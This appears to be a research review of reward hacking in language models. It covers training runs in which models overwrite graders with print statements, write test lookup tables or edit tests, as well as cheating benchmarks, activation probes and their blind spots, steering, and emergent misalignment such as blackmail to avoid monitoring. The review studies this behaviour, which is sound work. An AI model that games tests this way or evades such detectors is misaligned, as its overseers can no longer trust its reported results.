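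A model trying to cheat would have little reason to write correct tests for a broken function. Programming tutorials often follow a function with a few tests, and the models may just have copied that habit. Wu and Tang count any rewriting of the test function as attempted hacking, but these two examples are also real attempts at the task, so they are honest solutions that happened to overwrite the grader. On this reading, the models didn't retreat from early hacking. They dropped a harmless habit that lowered their reward, and later found a version of it that earned reward. Hacking would then have developed directly from an ordinary coding habit, though two examples can't establish how typical this was.

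By step 100, Phi's test function only printed "All tests pass", and the function above it did not solve the problem. The response still received the full reward of 3.5.

Wu and Tang attribute the return to test rewriting to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. This is plausible because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, here 16 attempts at the same problem. Suppose 15 attempts earn 0.5 for compiling, and one prints a success message and earns 3.5. The average is 0.69, so the hack is 2.81 above it. If eight of the others had solved the problem and also earned 3.5, the average would be 2.19 and the hack would be 1.31 above it. Training would also reinforce the eight honest solutions.

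Two experiments tested this idea. The first switched the models to easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving honestly and never took up the print-statement hack, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still took it up. The second limited how many correct solutions could affect each training update, with caps ranging from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts per step. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and brought successful hacking sooner in both models.

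The caps are good evidence that honest solutions and hacks compete. They are weak evidence about whether the two use separate mechanisms, because training strengthens whichever behaviour is rewarded, however much machinery they share.

### Did honest practice improve the hacks?

Since the later hacks worked and the early ones didn't, Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase improved the models' understanding of what would pass. They infer this from the order of events and did not run an experiment that removed only the honest phase.

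The caps on honest successes come closest to testing whether models learned to hack by succeeding at honest work, and the results count against it. If models had learned this way, training on fewer honest successes should have delayed the good hacks, but the good hacks appeared earlier. The suggestion could still be true, because failed honest attempts still affected the updates, and even a short honest phase might have taught the models enough.

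Honest practice alone isn't enough for hacking to develop. Wu and Tang also trained both models for 200 steps without access to the test function, then gave them access for a final evaluation. Phi hacked in 2.5% of cases and Llama in 1.9%. The experiment can't show whether those models would have learned to hack faster than untrained ones if training had continued with access.

The printed code suggests a simpler explanation, in which the model does not need a better understanding of anything to find the hack. Phi's test function at step 5 already ended by printing "All tests passed." after its checks, and the later hack is much the same function without the checks. A model that varies its output between attempts would sooner or later leave them out and receive a reward of 3.5, and training would then strengthen that version.

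How much skill a model needs before it hacks depends heavily on the hack. In Beigi and colleagues' setup, a model could hack by changing a test run through `conftest.py`, which takes some knowledge of how the testing tool works, whereas a print statement takes almost none. That may be why their Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up hacking in only 8% of attempts, compared with 65% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Wu and Tang's Llama had only 3 billion parameters and finished with a hack rate of 78.9%.

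### Do stronger models hack more?

If models hack using ordinary skill, we might expect more skilled models to hack more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found roughly this in the small reinforcement learning agents of the time. They trained networks of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations, including traffic control and a pandemic. Larger networks often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

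In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving fast and left the passengers stuck. This dramatic shift in behaviour doesn't imply a new mechanism, because both policies work by setting the car's acceleration, and a modest change in that number could decide whether the car ever merges. The networks were also trained separately, so the shift didn't happen inside any one of them.

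A recent benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite. Coding agents had to build 30 substantial programs, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the features. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the reward hacking gap. Every model did very well on the visible tests, but stronger models did much better than weaker ones on the hidden tests, so their gap was smaller.

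Most of the gap between visible and hidden test scores in SpecBench isn't hacking as this report defines the term. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Usually, the features worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had produced. The program was a poor but real attempt at a database. SpecBench mainly shows that stronger models build better software, which is compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that stronger agents are better at exploiting a bad reward.

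In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. This table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program around Codex kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

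The same model wrote both kinds of program in the same run, and a selection rule outside the model determined which were kept. Building the table took programming skill, since the fake compiler had to hash each input, look up the answer and emit assembly code to print it. This is probably the clearest example of the continuity thesis in a modern coding agent, at least as far as skills go.

Among current models, general capability does not reliably predict how often they hack. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its cybersecurity tests and thinks that training methods, including alignment training, matter a lot. Gray Swan's December 2026 results suggest the same. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported, while openly available models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the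 worst. According to Fakti.bg, the hacking rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Gray Swan's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that models often learn to hack when training rewards them for passing a check.

Phan and colleagues tested nine agents on ten kinds of task and found overall cheating scores from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The rates also varied widely from task to task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work episode but in only 2% of board games. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories, but did so in 62% of mathematics episodes. Whatever produces hacking in these models therefore depends strongly on the kind of work, so the overall score is a doubtful measure of a model's character.

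### Ability and propensity

A hack rate mixes several things together. To hack successfully, a model has to find a flaw, try to exploit it and carry out the exploit properly:

$$P(\text{hack}) = P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{try} \mid \text{find}) \times P(\text{work} \mid \text{try})$$

A skilled model that finds 90% of flaws, tries to exploit 2% of those and succeeds in 90% of its attempts would have a hack rate of about 1.6%. A weaker model that finds 20% of flaws, tries to exploit 10% of those and succeeds in 80% of its attempts would have about the same rate. The hack rate alone would not show that the skilled model has high ability to hack but little propensity to do so.

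Phan and colleagues planted clues that led to forbidden material, then measured how often models found the clues and how often they acted on the ones they found. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than three newer models from the same companies, and acted on a smaller share of those they found. The newer models therefore cheated more partly because they explored better and partly because they were more likely to act on a clue once they had found it.

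ImpossibleBench, in which Zhong and colleagues tested models from 2025, gives a cleaner comparison because it changes the prompt while keeping the model fixed. On programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases with a loosely worded prompt and in 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to how well the models solved the original, solvable problems.

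GPT-5 had the same weights in both conditions, so it had not lost the ability to cheat. This is strong evidence that a model's propensity to hack can change while its skill stays the same. However, the strict prompt also gives the model a third option, to stop and report the contradiction, which is neither hacking nor producing a program that passes. Phan and colleagues object that contradictory tests can lead a model to repair what looks broken and say so openly, which is hardly cheating. Some of the 92% may reflect confusion about what the user wanted, particularly as the loosest prompt asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests.

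Cheating methods also differed between developers. On software projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used special-casing, rigged comparisons, edited tests and code that gave different answers on repeated calls. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating attempts, so making the tests read-only was especially effective against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1. A model with a general drive to pass by any means would probably have switched to special-casing more readily, so Opus 4.1's cheating looks more like a specific habit. However, Beigi and colleagues' model did switch methods when it had time to do so during training.

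How often a model cheats can depend on its harness, the software that connects it to its tools, as well as its instructions. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of Phan and colleagues' episodes when it ran in Meta's own harness, and in 96.6% when it ran in a general-purpose one. The tendency to cheat is therefore a property of a model in a particular setting, and a small difference between two models' rates may have little to do with the models themselves.

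Hacking also distorts measurements of skill, so it is not always possible to say which models are similarly skilled. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating.

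The ability to explain exploits clearly doesn't by itself determine how often a model uses them. Beigi and colleagues gave models of similar size the same training on flawed tests. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended with the highest combined score in the comparison, 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of attempts, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct scored 0.78 and hacked in 65%. Beigi and colleagues think Llama's earlier safety training may have made it hack less.

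This evidence makes it hard to believe that hacking is just what happens when a model becomes skilled enough, but it doesn't show what is different inside a model that rarely hacks. A changed choice signal, a lack of dedicated hacking machinery or a preference for code that works on more inputs would each produce a low hack rate. Giving such a model the opening lines of a hack would show whether it could still finish one. Beigi and colleagues' gold-trained copy passed a weaker version of this test, since it could still explain most of the fixed hacks while hacking in only 3% of its own attempts. But explaining someone else's exploit might require only general knowledge of Python, which the copy could have kept even if it had lost some of the machinery for writing exploits.

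## What activations show while a model hacks

A model's activations differ reliably between hacks and honest attempts. The best detectors built on them score a hack higher than an honest attempt at the same problem about 99 times in 100. This doesn't settle whether hacking has its own mechanism, because activations reflect whatever text the model is writing, and a lookup table is different text from a general solution. It is much harder to find out how much of the signal comes from the code and how much from whatever led the model to write it.

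### A shortcut direction from everyday sentences

To build a direction, researchers need examples that differ in one property and, ideally, nothing else. Wu and Tang used 80 pairs of sentences about non-coding situations. In one pair, a metric rewards closing support tickets. One speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything, while the other plans to fix the underlying problem.

They ran the model on each sentence and recorded its activation at the last token, in layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model. To get the direction, they averaged the difference between the two sentences' activations over 60 of the pairs. They then tested it on the other 20 pairs, and the shortcut sentence scored higher than its partner in every one.

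Wu and Tang then scored the programs that Phi and Llama wrote while learning to overwrite their test function. The shortcut direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The average shortcut score rose with the hacking rate but stayed flat in runs where the models could not change the tests. Wu and Tang also built directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, but both tracked hacking less closely, and the evaluation-awareness score hardly changed in Llama.

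Sentences about support tickets can help to find hacks in Python, but these "non-coding" sentences still resemble reward hacking. In all three of the shortcut pairs that Wu and Tang print, someone games a metric. One pair involves support tickets, another an evaluator that looks for refusal keywords, and the third a satisfaction survey. The result therefore suggests that the model connects descriptions of gaming a metric with programs that do it. It doesn't show that hacking draws on a broader idea of a shortcut, such as cutting across a car park to save time.

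In the printed example pairs, the gaming speaker always says "I can" and the honest one always says "I should". If the remaining pairs follow this pattern, a direction could get all 20 held-out pairs right just by telling those two words apart. The deception and evaluation-awareness directions also got all their held-out pairs right, so this check doesn't show which directions are useful for finding hacks.

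The control directions are more informative, but they don't account for the most obvious difference between the programs, which is that the hacks print a success message. A direction related to scoring well might respond to that message. Rescoring the honest solutions with an added harmless line that prints "All tests passed" would show how much the message affects the scores.

### Hacks and honest attempts at the same problem

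In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) trained classifiers on features from sparse autoencoders. They report that signals of hacking often appear in activations before they appear in the final output. However, Jiang and colleagues point out that the classifiers' labels record whether a text came from a model trained to hack or from a control model. A classifier could therefore do well by telling the two models apart, without detecting hacking.

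Jiang and colleagues instead compared attempts by a single model, Qwen3-8B, at the same programming problem. The model had up to three turns to write code and received the test results between turns. On some problems it could edit the tests, and on others it could change only its solution. GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the 173,561 attempts. A simple rule labelled the rest as non-hacks because they had failed the visible tests without changing them. A person who had not seen the labels then checked 305 attempts and agreed with the labels on 97% of them.

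The researchers trained probes on 375 problems and tested them on 315 others. Their best probe that used only activations gives every token a score and averages the eight highest:

$$S = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 8}} \left(w \cdot h_i + b\right)$$

Here h_i joins the rescaled activations from layers 18 and 24 at token i. Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that hacks score high and other attempts score low. Averaging only the top scores helps when a hack occupies a small part of a program. If 8 tokens out of 200 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average over all tokens is 0.2, but S is 5.

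On new problems, this probe reached an AUC of 0.987 in comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

### Is the probe just reading the code?

Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 22 features of the finished files and no activations. Fifteen describe changes to the tests, such as the number of cases removed. The other seven describe the solution, including its length and the share of the tests' inputs and expected outputs that appears in it. The lookup table for `median` would be easy to catch with these features because it contains all three test lists.

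| What the detector uses | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 features of the finished files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Words and word pairs in the files | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Whether the test file changed | 0.772 | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| Activations and the 22 features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Overall, the activations and the 22 features perform almost equally well. The activations do better when the tests are read-only, so they contain some information that the features miss. But that information could easily come from something else in the text. When the researchers showed Qwen3-8B the finished files and asked whether they contained a shortcut, its answers scored 0.995 on the read-only problems.

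The judge's labelling method makes this almost inevitable. GPT-5.4 labelled attempts from the final files and test results, so its labels relied on evidence already visible from outside the model. It could not tell whether a median function that works only for odd-length lists was written that way by mistake or deliberately. Comparing activations with these labels therefore can't show that activations reveal anything about the model's reasons beyond what a careful reader could see in the code.

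A language model's activations at any token depend only on the text so far, including the prompt, earlier turns and the code it has already written. If someone pasted half a lookup table into the model's answer, the activations would be the same as if the model had written it. Activations recorded while Qwen3-8B reread finished files gave an AUC of 0.998, slightly higher than those recorded while it was writing. The most informative activations are therefore those from before the code reveals the hack.

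Jiang and colleagues applied their probe partway through the model's last turn, which was at most 600 tokens long. A tenth of the way through, the probe's AUC was 0.887 on problems with editable tests and 0.623 on those with read-only tests. A quarter of the way through, it was 0.896 and 0.716. These results don't establish that the probe gives early warning, because the model could also see its earlier turns and might already have changed the tests in one of them. On the read-only problems, predicting from the final turn's number alone gave an AUC of 0.732, higher than the probe's at either point. The probe reached 0.873 halfway through the turn, but by then the code might already have contained values copied from the tests.

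A cleaner experiment would stop the model before it writes any telltale code, sample many continuations from that point, and count how many are hacks. Because all the continuations start from the same activations, a probe at that point could predict the fraction that are hacks but not which ones. Researchers could then compare its predictions with those of a detector that sees only the text.

Some of the signal the probe detects is very shallow. In 93% of the hacks on read-only problems, the model named the shortcut in a comment. When the researchers used a method that translates activations into words, "hardcoded", "testData" and "expected" were stronger in hacks, while "candidate", "iterate" and "current" were weaker. But comments can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier based on this translated vocabulary still scored 0.969 on 2,132 programs that contained none of eight telltale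 words such as "hardcode", "expected" and "cheat".

Those programs came from later training runs, most of which penalised hacking. The same runs provide weak evidence of a continuum between hacks and honest solutions. The penalties missed 109 of 963 hacks, and many of the missed programs looked like general code. The vocabulary classifier gave the missed hacks an average score of +0.4, compared with +3.4 for the hacks that the penalties caught and −3.3 for honest solutions. The missed hacks are an unusual sample because another detector had already failed to recognise them, but some hacks do fall between the obvious hacks and the honest solutions.

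### Hacks that work and hacks that fail

On problems with editable tests, Jiang and colleagues' detectors trained only on successful hacks often ranked attempted hacks below honest attempts. The worst detector did so in 87% of comparisons (AUC 0.133), whereas detectors trained on all attempted hacks had AUCs of 0.946 or more. This suggests that hacks do not all produce the same strong internal signal. If they did, a detector trained on successful hacks should also recognise failed ones.

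The labels explain much of this. Only 333 of the 2,478 hacks on the editable test problems counted as successful, so most hacks were labeled as something these detectors should not flag. But the labels don't explain all of it. The researchers trained another activation probe to separate successful hacks from honest attempts, leaving out the failed hacks, and it still scored only 0.51 at finding attempted hacks. A probe trained on the same number of attempted hacks, 294, scored 0.94, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the low score.

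One explanation is that successful hacks, unlike most honest attempts, pass the visible tests. A separate probe could predict from the activations whether an attempt would pass, with an AUC of 0.98, but its AUC for detecting hacks was 0.35. The activations therefore contain information about both success and shortcuts, and a probe meant to detect shortcuts can learn to detect success instead. Jiang and colleagues say passing doesn't fully account for the reversal, and the successful hacks also came from relatively few problems.

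This is some evidence against a single choice signal so prominent that any probe would find it, though a weaker one could still exist. When the tests were read-only, most hacks succeeded, and the probe that averages the eight highest scores reached 0.997 with either kind of label.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of hack share a signal. They trained several probes only on problems with editable tests, where 98% of hacks changed the test file, and then used them to find special-casing on the read-only problems. The probe that averages the top eight scores reached 0.959, but one that used only the last token reached just 0.592. Test tampering and special-casing could therefore appear to have much in common internally or almost nothing, depending on the probe.

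The higher score is more informative because it shows that a shared signal exists, even though other probes did not detect it. The two kinds of hack might share something mundane, such as the expected outputs that edited test files and lookup tables both tend to contain. After training on both kinds of hack, every probe scored at least 0.995 on the read-only problems.

### Invited shortcuts

The prompt encouraged most of these hacks. It included an instruction to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and, on read-only problems, a statement that recognising the example inputs and printing their expected outputs would count as success. Arguably, a model that does this is not hacking its reward, because the prompt has made special-casing part of the task. A probe trained on such examples might detect obedience to an unusual request rather than reward hacking.

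Jiang and colleagues checked this by removing the invitation and running the model again on the test problems. With read-only tests, the share of attempts that took a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 out of 4,000). Without retraining, the main activation probe separated these 37 from honest attempts at the same problems with an AUC of 0.978. It caught 73% of the shortcuts and flagged only 0.1% of honest attempts at a threshold that had given 1% false alarms on the main test set. The exact figures are uncertain because the shortcuts came from just ten problems, but the probe clearly isn't detecting only obedience to the invitation.

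Removing the phrase "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" from the prompt hardly changed how often Qwen3-8B edited the tests. It took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts on problems with editable tests, compared with 16.3% when the phrase was included. The probe again scored 0.978. The new prompt was only partly neutral, though, because the model still had explicit permission to rewrite the test file. Editing a file with permission isn't obviously cheating, even when the edit empties the tests.

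### Judging the same programs throughout training

Beigi and colleagues avoided the problem of changing code by asking the model their three questions about the fixed set of programs. They recorded its activations at the last token of each question, before it answered.

For each of the three abilities, they sorted questions by how well the model went on to answer them. One group had answers that scored 4 or 5, the other had answers that scored 0 or 1, and they left out those in between. They took the difference between the groups' average activations at step 200 as a direction and used it unchanged at every other stage of training.

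The directions identified good answers on held-out examples with an AUC of 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting the tests and 0.85 for reasoning about exploits. Scrambling the labels reduced these scores to near chance. Directions for coding success did worse, especially for predicting the tests and reasoning about exploits, so the three directions measure more than whether the model is good at programming.

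The program in the question could still reveal the answer. An always-equal object lends itself to a detailed explanation of how it would fool the tests, whereas a general median function does not. Beigi and colleagues partly addressed this by fitting the directions without one type of exploit and then testing on that type. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.81 and 0.86.

However, these directions are far from a signal that a model is hacking. They predict how well a model will assess an existing program, and they also work on programs that aren't hacks. They probably reflect skills that hacking and honest work can share, since even understanding exploits helps in writing better tests. They don't show what determines how a model uses those skills when it writes its own code.

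### Hacking and declining to hack

The comparison closest to a choice signal comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, in which Meek, Cox and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench. The model hacked in 42 of 103 long attempts at problems with contradictory tests. They split its reasoning into pieces about a sentence long. A second model marked the pieces in which Qwen was heading towards a hack and those in which it declined to hack, for example by deciding to submit a correct solution that would fail the tests.

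Meek and colleagues built a hack direction by comparing the hacking sentences in each attempt with the rest of the reasoning in the same attempt, and then averaging over attempts:

$$v_h = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{r \in R_h}\left[\mu_r(\text{hack}) - \mu_r(\text{rest})\right]$$

Here R_h is the set of attempts that contain hacking sentences, and μ_r is an average activation within attempt r. The decline direction v_d is built the same way. Comparing sentences within an attempt prevents the directions from just reflecting which problem the model was working on.

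One might expect the two directions to point in opposite ways, with a cosine near −1. Their cosine was actually +0.35, which corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees. After scaling both directions to length 1, one can draw them on a plane where the horizontal axis is what they share and the vertical axis is what distinguishes them:

$$\hat{v}_h \approx (0.82,\ 0.57) \qquad \hat{v}_d \approx (0.82,\ -0.57)$$

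Their cosine is 0.82² − 0.57², or about 0.35. The large horizontal part is weak evidence of overlap by itself, because two unrelated directions would also have a large one, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to 0, so 0.35 is a real overlap. Computing the cosine between the hack direction and a direction for another kind of sentence, such as one that notices a bug, would show how unusual 0.35 is.

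Meek and colleagues suggest that the shared part reflects finishing the task, since sentences about hacking and sentences about declining both tend to come late in a stretch of reasoning, when the model is about to act. To test this, they built a direction for approaching an action by comparing tokens 20 to 60 places before the end of a stretch of reasoning with tokens more than 200 places before the end. They excluded stretches that involved hacking or declining, and matched the two groups of tokens for how long the model had already been reasoning. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the shared part.

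That supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. A cosine of 0.63 means the action direction accounts for 0.63², or about 40%, of the shared part's squared length. Some of the rest may represent the topic of hacking, since a sentence that rejects a workaround still mentions one. When Meek and colleagues translated the shared part into words, the words included "anyway" and "hopefully", which fit a model wrapping up its work, but also "fake" and "workaround".

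They subtracted one scaled direction from the other to cancel the shared part and get a direction that distinguishes hacking from declining. A detector based only on the hack direction, v_h, would also respond when the model was about to submit honest work, because v_h includes the signs of being about to act.

The activations also suggest that hacking and honest problem solving share some machinery. As the model approached an action, its activations shifted along the action direction whether it was about to hack or to submit honestly. Their movement along the rest of the distinguishing direction depended on which it would do. This is roughly what one would expect if a shared process ends the reasoning and another signal determines the outcome. But a direction describes the result of a computation and doesn't identify the components that carried it out. Two different components could push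 activations the same way, and a single component could produce both the shared movement and the difference.

The comparison also leaves out honest problem solving. A model that declines to cheat has usually finished its honest work and is deciding whether to accept failure. The geometry is therefore evidence about how the model chooses between cheating and giving up, but it provides little evidence about whether the model uses the same mechanisms to write a lookup table as it does to write a general solution.

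The signal that distinguishes hacking from declining appears in brief spikes. The highest value in a short stretch of reasoning predicted a hack better than the average did. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues got better results from the eight highest-scoring tokens than from an average over the whole turn. A signal of the model's choice might matter at only a few tokens, after which the model continues the code it has begun. The spikes could equally be moments when the model spells out its plan in its reasoning, in which case the probe is again detecting what the model wrote.

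All of these detectors pass the weakest of the four tests for separate mechanisms, because they can read hacking or related skills from activations. Meek and colleagues' direction also passes a basic version of the steering test, since pushing activations along it, away from hacking, made Qwen3.5-27B hack much less often. None of the readings amounts to a double dissociation or shows that hacks and honest solutions pass a task's tests for different internal reasons. Either a model with two separate code-writers or a model with one code-writer and a choice signal would produce readings like these.

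## Whether models represent hacking as wrongdoing

If a signal inside a model determines whether the model hacks or solves a problem honestly, that signal might represent hacking as wrong. The model would be able to write a lookup table but would avoid writing one because it represents special-casing as cheating. A prompt or training run that presented hacking as permitted could then completely remove the boundary between hacking and honest problem solving.

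Models can label hacking as cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B programming problems and a function that returned the answers, and told it to solve the problems itself. After failing 23 times on one problem, the model wrote "I can't, I might cheat", and then cheated. It is much harder to tell whether the label had any influence on what the model did.

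"Wrong" can also mean incorrect, against the rules, or deceptive. The median function that works only for odd-length lists is incorrect but breaks no rule. A lookup table may break the rules, but it deceives nobody if a comment explains what it does. An experiment that seems to find a signal for wrongdoing may have found a signal for incorrect code or for broken rules.

### From test files to lying characters

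If hacking and other wrongdoing share a representation, a direction found in coding tasks should affect behaviour in other tasks. Meek and colleagues tested this with the direction that distinguishes hacking from declining to hack in Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning. They used it to steer the model away from hacking on 309 non-coding prompts from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of harmless tasks that a model can game. The share of hacked answers fell from 42% to 28%, so the direction also affects hacking outside coding.

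The transfer is fairly weak. On coding problems, a push of strength 2 cut hacking from 27% to 3%. The non-coding result took a push of strength 24, which Meek and colleagues chose using another 91 prompts from the same dataset. A push that large could change many things about an answer, although it didn't make the answers incoherent.

They also steered the model while it wrote short stories in which the main character would lose something by being honest. In one, a man's $900 stereo dies a week after the warranty ends, and he mails it to the manufacturer. A returns agent asks whether it was working before he shipped it. A second model judged whether each character lied. The table shows the share of stories with a lie, out of 20 per scenario at each setting.

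| Scenario | Away from hacking (−16) | No steering | Towards hacking (+16) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stereo | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| Missing loaf of bread | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Daughter's play | 10% | 15% | 35% |
| Scraped car | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| Stained sweater | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Exaggerated résumé | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Average | 27% | 33% | 56% |

Steering towards hacking clearly produced more lies on average. Steering away from it had a smaller effect, partly because lying became more common in the scenario about a job candidate with an exaggerated résumé. Without that scenario, the average rate of lying falls from 26% to 14%.

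The direction may represent trickery as a subject rather than the model's own dishonesty, since a model can write a lying character without lying itself. When Meek and colleagues translated the direction into words, the hacking end gave "disguised", "trick", "sinister" and "cunning", and the other end gave "confirm", "correct" and "continue". Of these words, only "sinister" is much of a moral judgement.

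The judge marked a sentence as declining if it accepted an honest failure or rejected a hack on principle, for example by calling it cheating. Subtracting the average for declining sentences therefore builds disapproval of cheating into the direction, whether or not disapproval normally stops the model from hacking. Rebuilding the direction from sentences that accept failure without condemning anything, and then repeating the stories, would show how much this affects the results.

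### When hacking spreads to other misbehaviour

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported that this happened to models that learned to hack in its training environments. The spread of misbehaviour to unrelated situations suggests that these models learned more than a coding trick.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described ways to hack them. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt.

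Jose and Stastny then put the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, a trading assistant learns that its firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking the rules, and the assistant can frame one. In another, the model can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor its internals. An automated auditor also ran 101 other scenarios. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to.

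The effect doesn't appear reliably in other models. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models at AISI. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, but GPT-OSS-120B became hardly more misaligned than a copy trained with the exploits disabled. In another setup, the models learned about the exploits from synthetic documents. Two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, trained identically except for the random seed, framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of cases. Blackmail and similar attempts to stop the monitoring were much rarer, at 4% and 10%.

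A model can learn to hack habitually without behaving much worse in general, so hacking probably doesn't require a broad disposition to do wrong. The model could still represent hacking more narrowly, as breaking the rules of the task, and this might not affect how it treats people in other situations.

Beigi and colleagues found that, across checkpoints, their combined score for explaining fixed hacks accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. The score began to rise about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did. But both rose during training, so the correlation may reflect little more than time spent on flawed tests. The copy they switched to the gold reward could still explain hacks but had almost stopped writing them. If its answers to the unrelated questions also improved, the misalignment would depend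 more on the habit of hacking than on understanding it.

Emergent misalignment is also poor evidence that a model represented the original behaviour as wrong. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained to express popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives bad intent even in these examples. The model may instead have learned to give answers that most people would dislike, which would include plans to harm humanity.

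### Telling the model to misbehave

The best evidence that framing matters comes from inoculation prompting. Researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour or describes it as acceptable, then remove it afterwards. Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered later questions in English, though still often in capitals.

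Jose and Stastny trained a model with instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable, for example by saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment score was close to that of models that had never learned to hack. The tests and available exploits were the same as in training without these instructions, so learning to write exploits can't by itself explain the wider misbehaviour.

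Permission doesn't seem to be necessary for this effect, which weakens the explanation that permission removed the wrongdoing. Tan and colleagues got a similar result with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which doesn't permit anything. They used it while training GPT-4.1 on examples of reward hacking, insecure code or unpopular tastes. Later misalignment was much lower in all three cases, though the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on. The effective instructions all make the training examples less surprising.

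This suggests an explanation that doesn't involve any judgement about hacking. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, assume that training pushes a trait to a level that depends on the reward and not on the prompt. The change that training has to make is then roughly

$$\Delta = T^* - T(C)$$

where T* is the level that earns the most reward and T(C) is the level the model already shows with prompt C. Suppose that the reward favours hacking in 95% of attempts. A model that hacks in 5% of attempts with an ordinary prompt has 90 percentage points to gain. If an instruction to hack raises the starting rate to 85%, only 10 points remain, and there is less change to spill over into other behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited more bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards.

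GRPO makes this explanation more plausible, because it reinforces nothing once every attempt at a problem is a successful hack. One could test the explanation by comparing checkpoints with and without inoculation whose weights had changed by the same amount. If the inoculated checkpoints were still less misaligned, the meaning of the instruction would matter independently of how much the weights changed.

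Inoculation may not work everywhere either. Golechha and colleagues found the highest average misalignment when they prompted the model to hack, but the rates were low and the error bars wide, so they drew no firm conclusion.

### Approval that doesn't stop the spread

An instruction applies only while it is in the prompt. Jose and Stastny also tried to make a more lasting change to how the model represents hacking. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weak tests.

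This worked on every behavioural measure they used. The model spoke favourably of hacking, kept to that view in debates, and rated its own hacks more highly than the original model did. If the boundary depended on the model's view of hacking, learning to hack should now have done little harm to its other behaviour.

The four runs that started from this model had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than the five ordinary hacking runs (0.25 to 0.36). The documents had raised misalignment somewhat before any reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but hacking raised it much further.

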